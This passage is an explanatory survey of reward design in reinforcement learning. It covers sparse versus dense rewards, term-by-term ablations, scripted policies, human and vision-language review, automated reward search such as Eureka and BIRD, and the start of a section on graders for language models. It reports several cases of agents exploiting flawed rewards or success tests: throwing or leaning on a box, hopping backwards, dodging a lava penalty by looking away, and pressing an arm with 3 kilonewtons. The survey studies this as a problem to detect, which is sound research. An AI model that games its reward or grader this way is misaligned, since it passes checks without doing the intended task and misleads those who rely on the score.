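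The dense reward produced faster drones on tracks without obstacles. When obstacles forced drones to fly away from the next gate before approaching it, those trained with the dense reward never completed a lap. A designer who tested only on clear tracks would have preferred the dense reward and missed this failure.

Pasumarti and colleagues say the progress reward discourages the detour. But a drone that flies two metres away from a gate and then returns loses two metres' worth of reward and gains it back, apart from a small effect of discounting. Flying round the obstacle may therefore still earn the highest return, in which case the reward would be hard to learn from rather than misspecified. *AirDreamer* (2026), about drones that navigate around obstacles, supports this reading. It describes the refusal to make a detour as a "local optimum", meaning a behaviour that small changes make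 worse even though a larger change would improve it. To address this, it keeps the progress reward small relative to the reward for reaching the goal. Pasumarti and colleagues compared their agents on lap time, speed, collisions and success. Scoring the sparse-trained drone on the progress reward as well would help show whether that reward is misspecified.

The sparse reward also covers more than finishing, since it rewards every gate and lap and penalizes crashes and abrupt commands. Drones trained with the same reward against an opponent won about 91% of their simulated races on average and coped with the obstacle tracks. The drone trained alone with this reward therefore failed on the complex track because of a learning problem that different training conditions could fix.

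### Two kinds of sparse reward

Researchers use the word "sparse" both for a reward of 1 at the goal and for a penalty of −1 at every step until the goal. If reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, and the agent reaches it at step $T$, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{goal}} = \gamma^{T-1}, \qquad G_{\text{time}} = -\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\gamma\,G_{\text{goal}} - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

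The second reward is the first multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so with discounting both rank all policies in the same order.

The two rewards can still be very different to learn from. The step penalty is equivalent to a larger goal reward plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1/(1 − γ) everywhere except at the goal. By Wiewiora's result, this shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as raising all the starting estimates by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Every action the learner tries then turns out worse than its estimate, so the learner moves on to actions it hasn't tried. A goal reward with estimates starting at zero doesn't encourage this exploration.

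*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compares two rewards in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. One gives a reward only at the goal, and the other gives −1 per step. The researchers returned the car to its start at random moments, which works much like a time limit. In a version where the goal was hard to find, these resets helped agents with the goal-only reward. They made little difference to agents with the per-step penalty, and the most frequent resets slightly hurt them. In the standard valley, where agents found the goal unaided, resets didn't help with either reward. A baseline that fails with one kind of sparse reward or one time limit may therefore succeed with another.

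If a fall ends the episode, the step penalty can also make falling immediately the best policy, as in the earlier delivery example. A reward of 1 at the goal does not create this incentive, because the agent gets the same reward for falling as for never finishing.

### When the completion signal is wrong

How useful this baseline is depends on how finishing is defined. In Lee and colleagues' package task, a simulated humanoid is supposed to stand behind a box, keep contact with it and push it to a destination. The benchmark counts any attempt that gets the box close enough to the destination as a success, however it got there. One agent succeeded by throwing the box, and another succeeded every time by leaning on it with its torso instead of using its hands. A reward for completion alone would not favor the intended method over these.

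Camera-based tests have similar flaws. Vasan and colleagues' UR5 task ends when the red target fills more than 1.5% of the image, so a program that only counts red pixels would also end the task if a different red object filled that much of it.

Errors in the success test bias the comparison in favour of the sparse-trained agent. That agent was rewarded only for passing the test, so it may have learned to exploit any gaps in it, whereas the dense-trained agent was also rewarded for other things. A second success test is therefore especially useful when the sparse-trained agent has the higher success rate.

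## Removing one reward term at a time

Comparing a dense reward with a reward for completion alone shows whether the dense reward helps as a whole, but not which of its terms help. Rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). A *reward ablation* tests the terms individually. The designer removes one term, trains a new agent on the rest, and checks whether that agent does the task better or worse.

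### The procedure and its cost

1. List the terms of the reward and choose a task metric that doesn't depend on them.
2. Train agents on the full reward with several seeds.
3. Set the weight of one term to zero, leave everything else alone, and train new agents with the same number of seeds.
4. Compare the two groups on the task metric.
5. Restore the term and repeat the test with the next one.

The altered reward can't be used to compare behaviour with and without a term, because removing the term changes the return even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose a walking robot is penalised 0.1 per step for effort over 1,000 steps. If it walks exactly as before, deleting that penalty raises its return by 100.

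An eight-term reward has nine versions to test, the full one and eight with one term missing. Training each with five seeds takes 45 runs. Testing every subset of the terms would take 2⁸ = 256 versions and 1,280 runs. The time per run depends on the task. In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) took about four hours on one graphics card to train a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, while the humanoid study cut training to 15 minutes.

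| Terms removed at once | Versions | Runs with five seeds | At 4 hours a run | At 15 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 45 | 7.5 days | 11 hours |
| One or two | 37 | 185 | 31 days | 46 hours |
| Any number | 256 | 1,280 | 213 days | 13 days |

For a reward with 20 terms, removing one at a time takes 105 runs, and testing every subset takes more than five million.

### What a change in success suggests

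If success clearly falls when a term is removed, the agent probably needed it. In *RAD* (2025), a study of self-driving cars, removing the penalty for hitting moving obstacles raised the collision rate from 0.089 to 0.238. If success rises, the term was probably harmful, like the DoorKey reward for holding the key at every step.

If the agent succeeds just as often without a term, the term may be *dead*, meaning it has no effect on what the agent learns. But another term may be encouraging the same behavior. The invented results below are for a robot that has to pick up a cup. One term rewards the hand for being near the cup, and another rewards it for moving closer.

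| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| All eight terms | 90% |
| Without the nearness term | 89% |
| Without the approach term | 91% |
| Without both | 12% |

Each of the two terms looks useless when removed alone because the other still guides the hand. Deleting both would break the agent. The safe course is to delete one, then repeat the ablation on the remaining seven terms.

Removing two terms together can also show that they serve different purposes. *FlowDPG* (2026) trained a real robot to open a case, handle the pod inside, close the case and put it down. One term rewarded progress within each stage, and another gave a bonus for reaching the next stage. The robot completed the whole sequence 80% of the time without the progress term, 76% without the stage bonus and 60% without either. Without either term, the reward no longer distinguished a case the robot had not yet opened from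 one it had opened and closed again. The robot often skipped the middle of the task and went straight to putting the case down.

Whether a term seems useful also depends on the metric. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a language model to use software tools. Without the reward term for giving the tools correct inputs, the model scored higher on one benchmark and 4.2 points lower on another.

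### Rolling a patient, grasping and parkour

In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated agent to roll an injured person from front to back without twisting the spine. They tested each version of the reward 100 times on each of five body models. An attempt succeeded if the agent completed the roll and stayed within safety limits.

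| Term removed | Average reward | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 264.8 | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| Penalty for turning the body round on the ground | 276.3 | 69.7% | 65.0% |
| Penalty for bending or twisting the spine | −75.1 | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Bonus for success | −56.1 | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Term for setting the person down gently | −29.7 | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the penalty for turning the body raised the average reward but lowered completion by almost 16 points. Without the penalty on the spine, more than half the rolls were still completed, but none was safe, so the metric should include safety as well as completion.

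Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FastGrasp*, removed ten terms one at a time from the reward for a robot that grasps objects from a table while driving past. With the full reward, the robot succeeded in 50.1% of simulated attempts on objects it had not seen in training. Removing any one of six terms, including one that rewarded the base for moving, reduced success to zero. Removing the penalty for abrupt commands lowered success only slightly, to 48.8%.

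The robot still succeeded 34.1% of the time without the term for holding the object steadily, even though that term is close to the definition of success. This may be because the formula for another term rewards the robot for touching the object with more fingers, but only while it holds the object steadily. The robot could still earn reward for a steady grip that way. Removing the touch term alone left success at 38.5%. The two terms may be partly redundant, but Tao and colleagues do not report removing both.

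Gagné-Labelle and colleagues removed 11 terms from their obstacle-crossing reward. They first trained four agents on the full reward and calculated a range that should contain the results of 90% of further agents trained on it. For the share of courses completed, that range was 87.3% to 100%.

| Term removed | Courses completed |
|---|---|
| Stumbling | 92.8% |
| Joint acceleration | 92.0% |
| Change in torque | 89.5% |
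| Joint position error | 83.6% |
| All feet in the air | 83.4% |
| Rotation of the body | 79.1% |
| Trotting | 65.8% |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 60.2% |
| Collision | 44.9% |
| Torque | 1.2% |
| Change in action | 0.2% |

Removing either the torque penalty or the penalty for sudden changes in action ruined the agent's performance. A designer might not have guessed this from the code, because the two penalties have similar purposes and one could seem redundant. Removing the penalty for changes in torque left all three of the study's measures within the expected range, so that term appears to have no effect.

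It is less clear why the two penalties mattered so much. Neither rewards the robot for crossing anything, and crossing the course would probably still earn the highest return without them. If so, removing them made the reward hard to learn from rather than misspecified, and a different learning algorithm might succeed without them. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues compared agents after 5,000 training iterations, a quarter of their full training length, so some removals may only slow learning down. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) plotted success during training, which helped separate such effects. Removing one term made a robot hand learn far more slowly, and removing another made its training unstable.

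An ablation can test only the terms already in the reward function. The parkour robot ran about 41% faster than its commanded speed, apparently because the term for heading towards the next goal gave full reward at any speed above the command. Removing a term would not reveal that the reward lacked an upper limit on speed. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the robot's actual speed with its commanded speed.

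### Why a removal can mislead

When a term is removed, the remaining weights are still tuned for the full reward, so the comparison favours the full reward, as Booth and colleagues observed of ablations in general. Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*. Their robot has four legs with wheels for feet, and its hip motors overheated on long journeys. They wanted it to lift its feet regularly to spread the load. Two penalties seemed to encourage this, one for uneven effort between the legs and one for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

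Matsuzawa and colleagues returned the weights to the lower values in their reward for rough ground, rather than setting them to zero. They trained three agents for each change. With only the uneven-effort weight reduced, the robot still lifted its feet. With only the abrupt-change weight reduced, one agent rolled on its wheels and the other two collapsed during training. With both reduced, all three agents rolled on their wheels.

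The joint removal suggests that training became unstable because a weak penalty for abrupt changes was paired with a strong penalty for uneven effort. The single removal alone would have suggested that stable training needs a strong penalty for abrupt changes. Three seeds are too few to be sure which explanation is right. A fairer test would retune the remaining weights after each removal, but trying even four settings would increase the removal runs for an eight-term reward from 40 to 160.

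Removing a term also changes the scale of the reward, which can matter more than the information in the term. In *DriveMLP* (2026), deleting a speed term lowered a driving score from 90.4 to 87.4. Replacing normalized distance with raw distance lowered it to 50.5, although the reward still depended on the same quantity. Removing Tao and colleagues' term for a steady grip could change the scale a lot, because the term doubles at every step the robot holds on and reaches 32,768 before weighting after one second, or 15 steps.

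Removing a term can also change the sign of the total reward. Without its reward for staying upright, a walking robot may receive only penalties, so the best policy is to fall at once, as in the earlier delivery example. The ablation would make the term look necessary, even though any other positive reward of the same size might have worked as well. Replacing the term with a constant equal to its average value, instead of zero, avoids this problem.

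The third difficulty is chance, and many published ablations have too few runs to account for it. In *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), success rates had standard deviations of up to 5.7 points across three evaluation seeds. If the standard deviation between training runs is 5 points, the difference between two versions has to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant with three runs each, about 7 points with five, and nearly 5 with ten.

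Small published differences look doubtful by this standard. *PGTT* (2025) tested a four-legged robot on stairs with 7 cm steps. It succeeded 83.4% of the time with the full reward, 75.5% without a term for the timing of the feet, and 82.6% without a penalty for foot contact, a drop of only 0.8 points. The contact penalty could still be worth keeping, because it was meant to help in rare cases that hardly affect an average, such as a foot brushing the edge of a step. Single-seed comparisons are even weaker evidence. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) used single seeds to test variants of a shaping bonus on ten games, and even a median drop of 22.7 percentage points was not statistically significant.

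### Logging and rescoring the terms

A designer can learn something about each term without any extra training by recording what it contributes. When the reward is a weighted sum, the return is the sum of the terms' separate returns:

$$G = G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_k, \qquad G_i = w_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} f_i(t)$$

For the DoorKey agent that paced around the first room, such a log would show 7.5 from forward steps and nothing from the goal. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an AI agent ran a series of experiments on a walking robot, found the breakdown by term more informative than the total, because the weights differed between experiments. In early experiments the penalties almost cancelled the reward for following the commanded speed, while in the best run they were small compared with that reward.

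Gagné-Labelle and colleagues attribute the lack of effect of their torque-change penalty to its weight, which is a million times smaller than the weight on changes in action. But torques can be much larger numbers than actions, so the size of the penalty has to be judged by its weight multiplied by the measured change in torque.

A penalty may contribute zero because it has no effect on training or because the agent has learned to avoid it. In the patient-rolling study, the penalty for lifting the person off the ground was zero for the full reward and for every version in the table. Training without that penalty would show which explanation is right. Logs can also look the same for different failures. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of Eureka, a system in which a language model revises reward code using statistics for each term. In the package task, those statistics did not show that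 the humanoid was throwing the box.

The designer can also use stored episodes to calculate what each episode would have earned without a given term, by subtracting that term's contribution, $G_i$, from the episode's return. Scoring all 256 subsets of eight terms this way takes seconds. If deleting a term changes the order of good and bad episodes, the term was helping to separate them, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can measure how much. Two terms whose contributions rise and fall together across episodes may be redundant, like nearness and approach in the cup example.

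Rescoring stored episodes without a reward term leaves the agent's behaviour fixed, while retraining without the term lets the behaviour change. If no stored episode contains a crash, removing the crash penalty changes none of the returns, but an agent trained without the penalty might crash constantly. Rescoring is therefore better for choosing which terms to test by retraining than for replacing the retraining.

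Removing whole groups of terms is another way to save runs. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) grouped its driving measures into safety, progress and comfort. With the safety group alone, the car avoided collisions but made poor progress, and adding the progress group greatly improved the overall score. For eight terms in three groups, removing one group at a time takes 20 runs with five seeds. Removing a group can also reveal a redundant pair if both terms are in that group.

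### Choosing terms from objectives

A designer who starts with few terms has fewer to remove. The humanoid study found that fewer than ten terms were enough for robust walking. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), which studies simulated users of computer interfaces, recommends starting with a bonus for completing the task. For harder tasks, it recommends adding guidance, such as a distance term. It recommends adding an effort penalty only if the movement is unstable.

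In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a more formal procedure, partly to prevent the double counting that Knox and colleagues had listed as a warning sign. The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic, for example, matters because it saves time, so the underlying objective is to minimise time. The designer then finds a measure for each underlying objective, which Shi and Knox call an *outcome variable*, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

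The designer next removes variables that others already account for. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which, scores each by how hard it is to measure, and marks the ones the reward must cover. A variable is covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. For a self-driving car, the marked variables might be injuries and repair bills. If injuries depend on collision severity, and repair bills depend on collision severity and wear, then selecting collision severity and wear covers both outcomes with two terms. Every path from a root cause to a marked variable must pass through a selected variable. Finding the set with the lowest total score is a standard problem called minimum cut, which a program can solve quickly.

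The set of terms that costs least to measure may still contain overlapping terms. Suppose measuring collision severity costs 2, wear 1 and injuries 5. If measuring the repair bill costs 4, the program selects severity and wear, for a total of 3. If measuring the repair bill costs only 0.5, the program selects severity and the repair bill, for a total of 2.5, and both include collision damage. The designer chooses the weights afterwards and can use them to correct for this overlap.

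To set the weights, a program generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and a person picks the better one in each pair. Someone who prefers a 20-minute trip for $10 to a 30-minute trip for $4 values a minute at more than 60 cents. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the program selects the next pair to split the remaining range roughly in half. With two weights, ten answers can narrow the range about a thousandfold. Shi and Knox note that the answers can never conflict, because the program never presents a pair that earlier answers already decide. For the same reason, it cannot detect a mistaken answer, which may permanently rule out the right weights.

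The framework also depends on the designer's graph and measures. If the graph omits a cause of an outcome, the agent may score well on the selected variables without achieving the outcome. Marklund and colleagues analysed this confusion of means and ends. Shi and Knox's example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, which would penalise a car for braking hard to avoid a child and barely penalise it for hitting one at low speed. Shi and Knox advise using several measures when an agent could exploit one.

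Shi and Knox report no training experiments, so it is not yet known whether agents learn well from rewards built this way. They allow designers to add shaping terms if the agent gets too little guidance, and those terms would need testing like any others. For a reward with three terms, testing all eight subsets with five seeds each would take only 40 runs.

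## Looking at the behaviour behind a high score

Every check described so far produces a number, such as a return or a success rate. An agent can score well on all of them and still behave unacceptably, because a measure covers only the behaviour its author thought of. Two other checks examine the behaviour itself. In one, people watch recordings of trained agents and rate what they see. In the other, a programmer writes a *scripted policy*, a fixed routine meant to earn reward without doing the task, and runs it to see how much it earns.

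*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, used both checks on hand-written rewards from robot benchmarks. The study is mainly about automated reward design, in which a language model takes over the designer's trial and error, but the researchers also wanted to know whether agents that score well after this process behave as people intended.

### A language model in the designer's place

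The study puts 14 published methods into one framework, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design). Most of them share a loop whose best-known version comes from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). One recorded round of Eureka, on a Meta-World task in which a robot arm presses a button, went as follows:

1. The language model read the task description and the simulator's code, but not the benchmark's own reward, and wrote eight reward functions.
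2. A program checked that all eight ran without errors.
3. PPO trained one agent on each reward for a million steps.
4. The program measured how often each agent pressed the button. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst 0%.
5. Eureka kept the best reward and told the model how its components, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised that reward for the next round.

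The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same instructions, so the quality of a single draft depends partly on chance. Some of the range may instead come from variation in training, because each reward was used in only one training run.

The methods differ in how they carry out each step. Some, like CARD, screen draft rewards on stored episodes before training. Supervised methods choose between rewards using the benchmark's success signal or its hand-written reference reward. Unsupervised methods use neither. For example, RDA uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rate frames from a recording.

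The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 tasks. One language model wrote every reward, and five of the six methods trained 40 agents per search. REvolve, which improves several separate groups of rewards by mutation and recombination, did best on every set of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly raised benchmark scores:

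- showing the model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring each reward by task success
- evaluating the saved copy of the agent that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final copy

With 30 tests, chance alone could make one useless choice look helpful. Adding an analysis of the agent's behaviour to the prompt did not clearly raise the benchmark score. That score was the only measure of benefit, so the analysis might still improve how an agent does its task.

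While building their own method, the researchers also tried a screen that checked whether a draft reward gave more to an expert demonstration than to random behaviour. This screen was also useless, because it rejected none of about 600 drafts. After trying 24 configurations, the researchers had a method that added five simple choices to RDA. This method and a supervised variant ranked above all six published methods.

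### Rating completion and naturalness separately

For the human review, two of the study's authors watched 257 recordings of agents in random order, without knowing which method had produced each agent. They used five-point scales to rate *completion* (whether the agent achieved the task) and *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way they expected).

A single rating would mix the two questions. A robot that throws a box to its destination has completed the delivery, but a rater with only one scale would have to decide how much to lower the score for throwing it.

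The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same episode, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's, runs from −1 to 1.

| Benchmark | Recordings | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (running, balancing, reaching) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
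| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations have different causes. In Assistax, a robot arm helps a simulated person with tasks such as eating and brushing teeth. The raters' scores were more generous than the benchmark's. Raters could see the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether the tool touched the right spot, which the benchmark had data on.

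On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark. They gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, and the video showed enough for them to mark every one as high-confidence. With so many ratings at the bottom of the scale, the correlation was very unlikely to be high.

Across all four benchmarks, the raters considered 75 recordings complete or nearly complete, and at least 11 of those (15%) very unnatural. The true share may be higher because the raters didn't judge naturalness on the MuJoCo tasks.

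### A walk that needn't look like walking

The HumanoidBench recordings covered two tasks, walking and crawling through a tunnel. Nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward. All nine flailed their way forward, and the raters judged their behaviour unnatural.

The reward formulas help explain why. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, define the reward for walking as a product:

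$$R_{\text{walk}} = \text{height} \times \text{upright} \times \text{effort} \times \text{speed}$$

The height factor is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 m above the ground, the upright factor is 1 when the torso is nearly vertical, and the speed factor is 1 at speeds of 1 m/s or more. The effort factor varies only between 0.8 and 1, so even the most violent flailing reduces the reward by at most a fifth. The formula has no term for the legs, the arms or the direction the robot faces.

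The reward for crawling is mostly a sum:

$$R_{\text{crawl}} = \text{tunnel} \times (0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.25\,\text{low} + 0.25\,\text{orientation} + 0.4\,\text{speed})$$

The tunnel factor is 1 as long as the robot's sideways position is within the tunnel's width. A robot that gets into the crawling position and stays there collects up to 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6 per step, or nearly 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The benchmark's threshold for success is a return of 700. The penalty for flailing is at most 0.02 per step.

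Training may settle on a strange gait even when an ordinary one would earn far more reward, so an odd-looking agent doesn't prove that the reward function is at fault. To rule out a training failure, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained agents. Neither policy was learned, so the high reward must come from the hand-written formula.

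As in the bicycle experiment, the speed term rewards forward motion but does not penalize backward motion. A crawling robot that moves forward at 1 m/s half the time and backward the other half can earn an average of up to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from this term, on top of the 0.6 it gets for its position. It can therefore score as much as 800 over an episode without making net progress.

By these formulas, the two rewards have somewhat different flaws. Proper crawling at 1 m/s earns up to 1 per step, more than rocking, so the policy that maximises the crawling reward may well be proper crawling. But rocking already scores high enough to count as success. In the walking task, hopping backwards and walking normally can both approach the maximum, so the reward doesn't distinguish them and the agent may learn whichever is easier to find.

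Sferrazza and colleagues define forward speed in two ways, once along a fixed axis of the simulated world and once relative to the robot's body, so reading the paper doesn't settle which one the software uses. The scripted policy's high reward suggests that it uses the fixed-axis definition, because a backward hop could earn the full speed reward only under that one.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scored these tasks by average forward speed instead of the reference reward in its main comparison of methods. That measure would catch rocking, because a rocking robot's average forward speed is about zero, but a robot that hops backwards along the right axis would still get full marks.

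A designer can write a scripted policy by going through the reward term by term and looking for the easiest way to satisfy each. In the DoorKey example with a reward for every forward step, a few lines of code that made the agent pace around the first room would have exposed the flaw. Writing a script is like comparing imagined episodes before training, except that the simulator calculates the reward, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. A script that earns little reward is only weak evidence that the reward function is sound, because a trained agent may find a trick the designer missed. Scripts are also hard to write for a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

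### A robot that scratches with three kilonewtons

In the most alarming recording, from Assistax, the robot was supposed to scratch an itch on a person's arm. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, set the target force at 3 newtons, a thousandth of that. The reward has one term for being near the itch, worth up to 1 per step, and a bonus for scratching it:

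$$4 \times \frac{v}{v^*}e^{-v/v^*} \times \frac{f}{f^*}e^{-f/f^*}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the tool, $f$ is the force, and the starred values are their targets. The bonus is highest, at about 0.54, when both are on target. With the speed on target, a force of 6 newtons gives 74% of the maximum and 30 newtons gives almost nothing. At 3,000 newtons the bonus is zero, the same as when the robot doesn't touch the arm.

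The formula therefore withholds a bonus when the agent uses excessive force but never subtracts anything. One crushing step in an episode of 1,000 lowers the agent's return by less than 0.05% of the highest possible return. If an agent sometimes slams into the arm on its way to a good scratching position, the reward gives it little incentive to stop.

For comparison, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports that ISO/TS 15066, the safety specification for robots that work beside people, does not allow even accidental contact to go beyond the onset of pain. The simulated figure may overstate the force on a real arm, because Assistax saves computing time by modelling bodies as simple rigid shapes, which don't give way as flesh does. But the designers' reward should still have treated a force a thousand times too large as a serious failure.

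Assistax also includes an optional reward for a person's preferences, which by default gives the maximum score for forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. The scratching robot scored poorly on this second measure, which exposed the problem. However, the measure also only withholds reward for excessive force, so a single brief blow would barely lower the total.

### How far to trust the raters

There were only two raters, and both were authors who knew the purpose of the study. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion, on the 24 recordings both rated, and 0.54 for naturalness, on 17 recordings. When a rater saw the same recording again without warning, they repeated their completion score 84% of the time and their naturalness score 62% of the time.

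Raters can be expected to disagree somewhat about naturalness, because people may have no clear idea how a robot arm should close a drawer. The raters were highly confident in 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World, 47% on Assistax and 100% on HumanoidBench, where the robot has a human shape and people know what walking looks like. The finding that none of the nine high-scoring humanoids moved naturally is therefore much more reliable than any fine ranking of robot arms by naturalness. The researchers similarly defend their negative result by saying they expect most people would agree with it.

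Unnatural movement can be a flaw even when it meets a task's stated objective. HumanoidBench states the objective of its walking task as keeping a forward speed close to 1 m/s without falling, and a robot that hops backwards at 1 m/s does that. Someone who only needs the robot to cross a room might reasonably not count the hopping as a flaw. But the task is called walking, and frantic movement would wear out a real robot and endanger people nearby. The 3-kilonewton press is harmful whether or not a rater finds it natural.

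Some camera views also caused errors by hiding the part of the scene that showed whether the agent had succeeded, and the researchers had to render those recordings again. They also found errors in some task descriptions. Force isn't visible, so a rater watching a robot scratch an arm needs a force reading next to the picture. The correlation for Assistax is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76, because it is based on only five tasks.

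### A vision-language model as the reviewer

Human review is slow, so several methods have a model do it. In *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a language model reviewed records of failed attempts to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It detected that the agent was moving back and forth to collect a reward for exploring, and a second model changed the reward to favour places the agent hadn't visited. The agent then kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent avoided the penalty by looking up or down so that it couldn't see the lava. A third revision restricted how far the agent could tilt its view.

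Two of these three problems were loopholes, and the second loophole came from a repair. But Li and colleagues had the model examine only failed attempts, so it would have missed an agent that succeeded in an unacceptable way.

RDA, a method from Lee and colleagues, reviews every trained agent, whether it succeeds or not. A vision-language model breaks the instruction into subtasks. It is then given several episodes and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model uses the reasons to revise the subtasks and the code.

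When the model detected that the humanoid in the package task was leaning on the box, for example, it multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so that pushing without both hands earned nothing. In an early round, the humanoid delivered the box every time, so a success rate would have shown no room for improvement. But its score for following the instruction was only 0.30 in that round, and later rounds raised it to 0.68.

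Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the hand-written rewards. Its success rate was 42%, slightly below Eureka's and far above the 8% for the hand-written rewards. On two test tasks, adding the visual review to a version of Eureka raised the instruction-following score from 0.35 to 0.82.

These figures are weaker evidence of better behaviour than they appear, because another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, produced the instruction scores. If it misses the same flaws as GPT-5, which guided the search, the search could settle on behaviour with those flaws without lowering the final score. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to check this. RDA's reviewer also sees the values of the reward's components. These can show things that images can't, such as contact, but the code under review computes them, so a mistake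 in that code can mislead the reviewer.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a vision-language judge against benchmark scores. On low-scoring agents, the judge's scores were about as close to the benchmark as people's were. On high-scoring agents, its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. Such a judge therefore guides a search less reliably as the agents improve. However, the judge may be right in some of these disagreements, since a high HumanoidBench score can be undeserved.

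The judge also misses whatever happens between frames. In this study it saw 20 frames per episode, or about one per second in HumanoidBench's 20-second episodes, which is too few to follow a gait or catch a brief blow. The researchers recommend giving the judge measured quantities such as speed. Their own unsupervised method did show the judge the simulator's state, but still didn't produce agents that were consistently both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

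### When machine-written rewards score higher

Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards beat hand-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The hand-written rewards came from active researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings suited those rewards. The comparison is therefore good evidence that expert rewards, even finished ones, often limit an agent's performance, but it doesn't show whether those rewards were misspecified or only hard to learn from.

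Eureka's result also doesn't show that the language model understood the tasks better than the experts. Eureka could train 400 agents per task, running five separate searches with five rounds of 16 rewards each, whereas the experts in the food-and-water study tried about four rewards each. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a hand-written reward, it produced a better reward than either the hand-written one or an ordinary search. They suggest that people are good at identifying what matters in a task and worse at turning it into a reward.

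Eureka also chose its rewards using the same metric that decided the comparison, which for a running humanoid was forward speed. Ma and colleagues ran another search in which a person described in plain words what was wrong with the robot's movement. When they showed 20 people videos of both results, a large majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower.

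A search can also inherit flaws from a hand-written reward. On HumanoidBench and Assistax, the supervised methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* never showed the reference reward to the language model, but they used it to choose between the model's drafts. A draft that taught an agent to exploit the reference reward was therefore more likely to be kept. The researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness is part of the objective, but they did not test this by varying the model.

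Human review could supply that missing part, but it takes longer as the search grows. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) argues that rating every candidate by hand largely defeats the purpose of automation. The HumanoidBench searches in the BIRD comparison trained about 3,700 agents, and watching one 20-second episode of each would take about 21 hours. In the Gran Turismo method, models make most of the comparisons and a person comments only on the selected agent. Watching only the best agent from each round of the HumanoidBench searches would take about two and a half hours, while the searches themselves used roughly 2,200 GPU-hours.

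## Hand-written graders for language models

Language models also learn from hand-written rewards, particularly in mathematics and programming. The reward usually comes from a program, called a *grader* or *verifier*, that examines a finished response and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An episode is one response to one question, and the actions are the *tokens*, or pieces of text, that the model writes. Most graders have no shaping terms, but their authors must still anticipate the many ways a model might write an answer.

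### From a response to a reward

A grader for mathematics extracts the final answer, which the model is usually told to put in a box, and compares it with an answer key. A grader for code runs the program on a set of tests. Some rules check only the format, such as whether the box contains anything, and others penalize long responses.

Most of the studies described here used an algorithm called GRPO. Like the method that trained the video model on puzzles, it favours responses that score above the average for the same question. It measures this with an *advantage*, calculated from each reward $r_i$:

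$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

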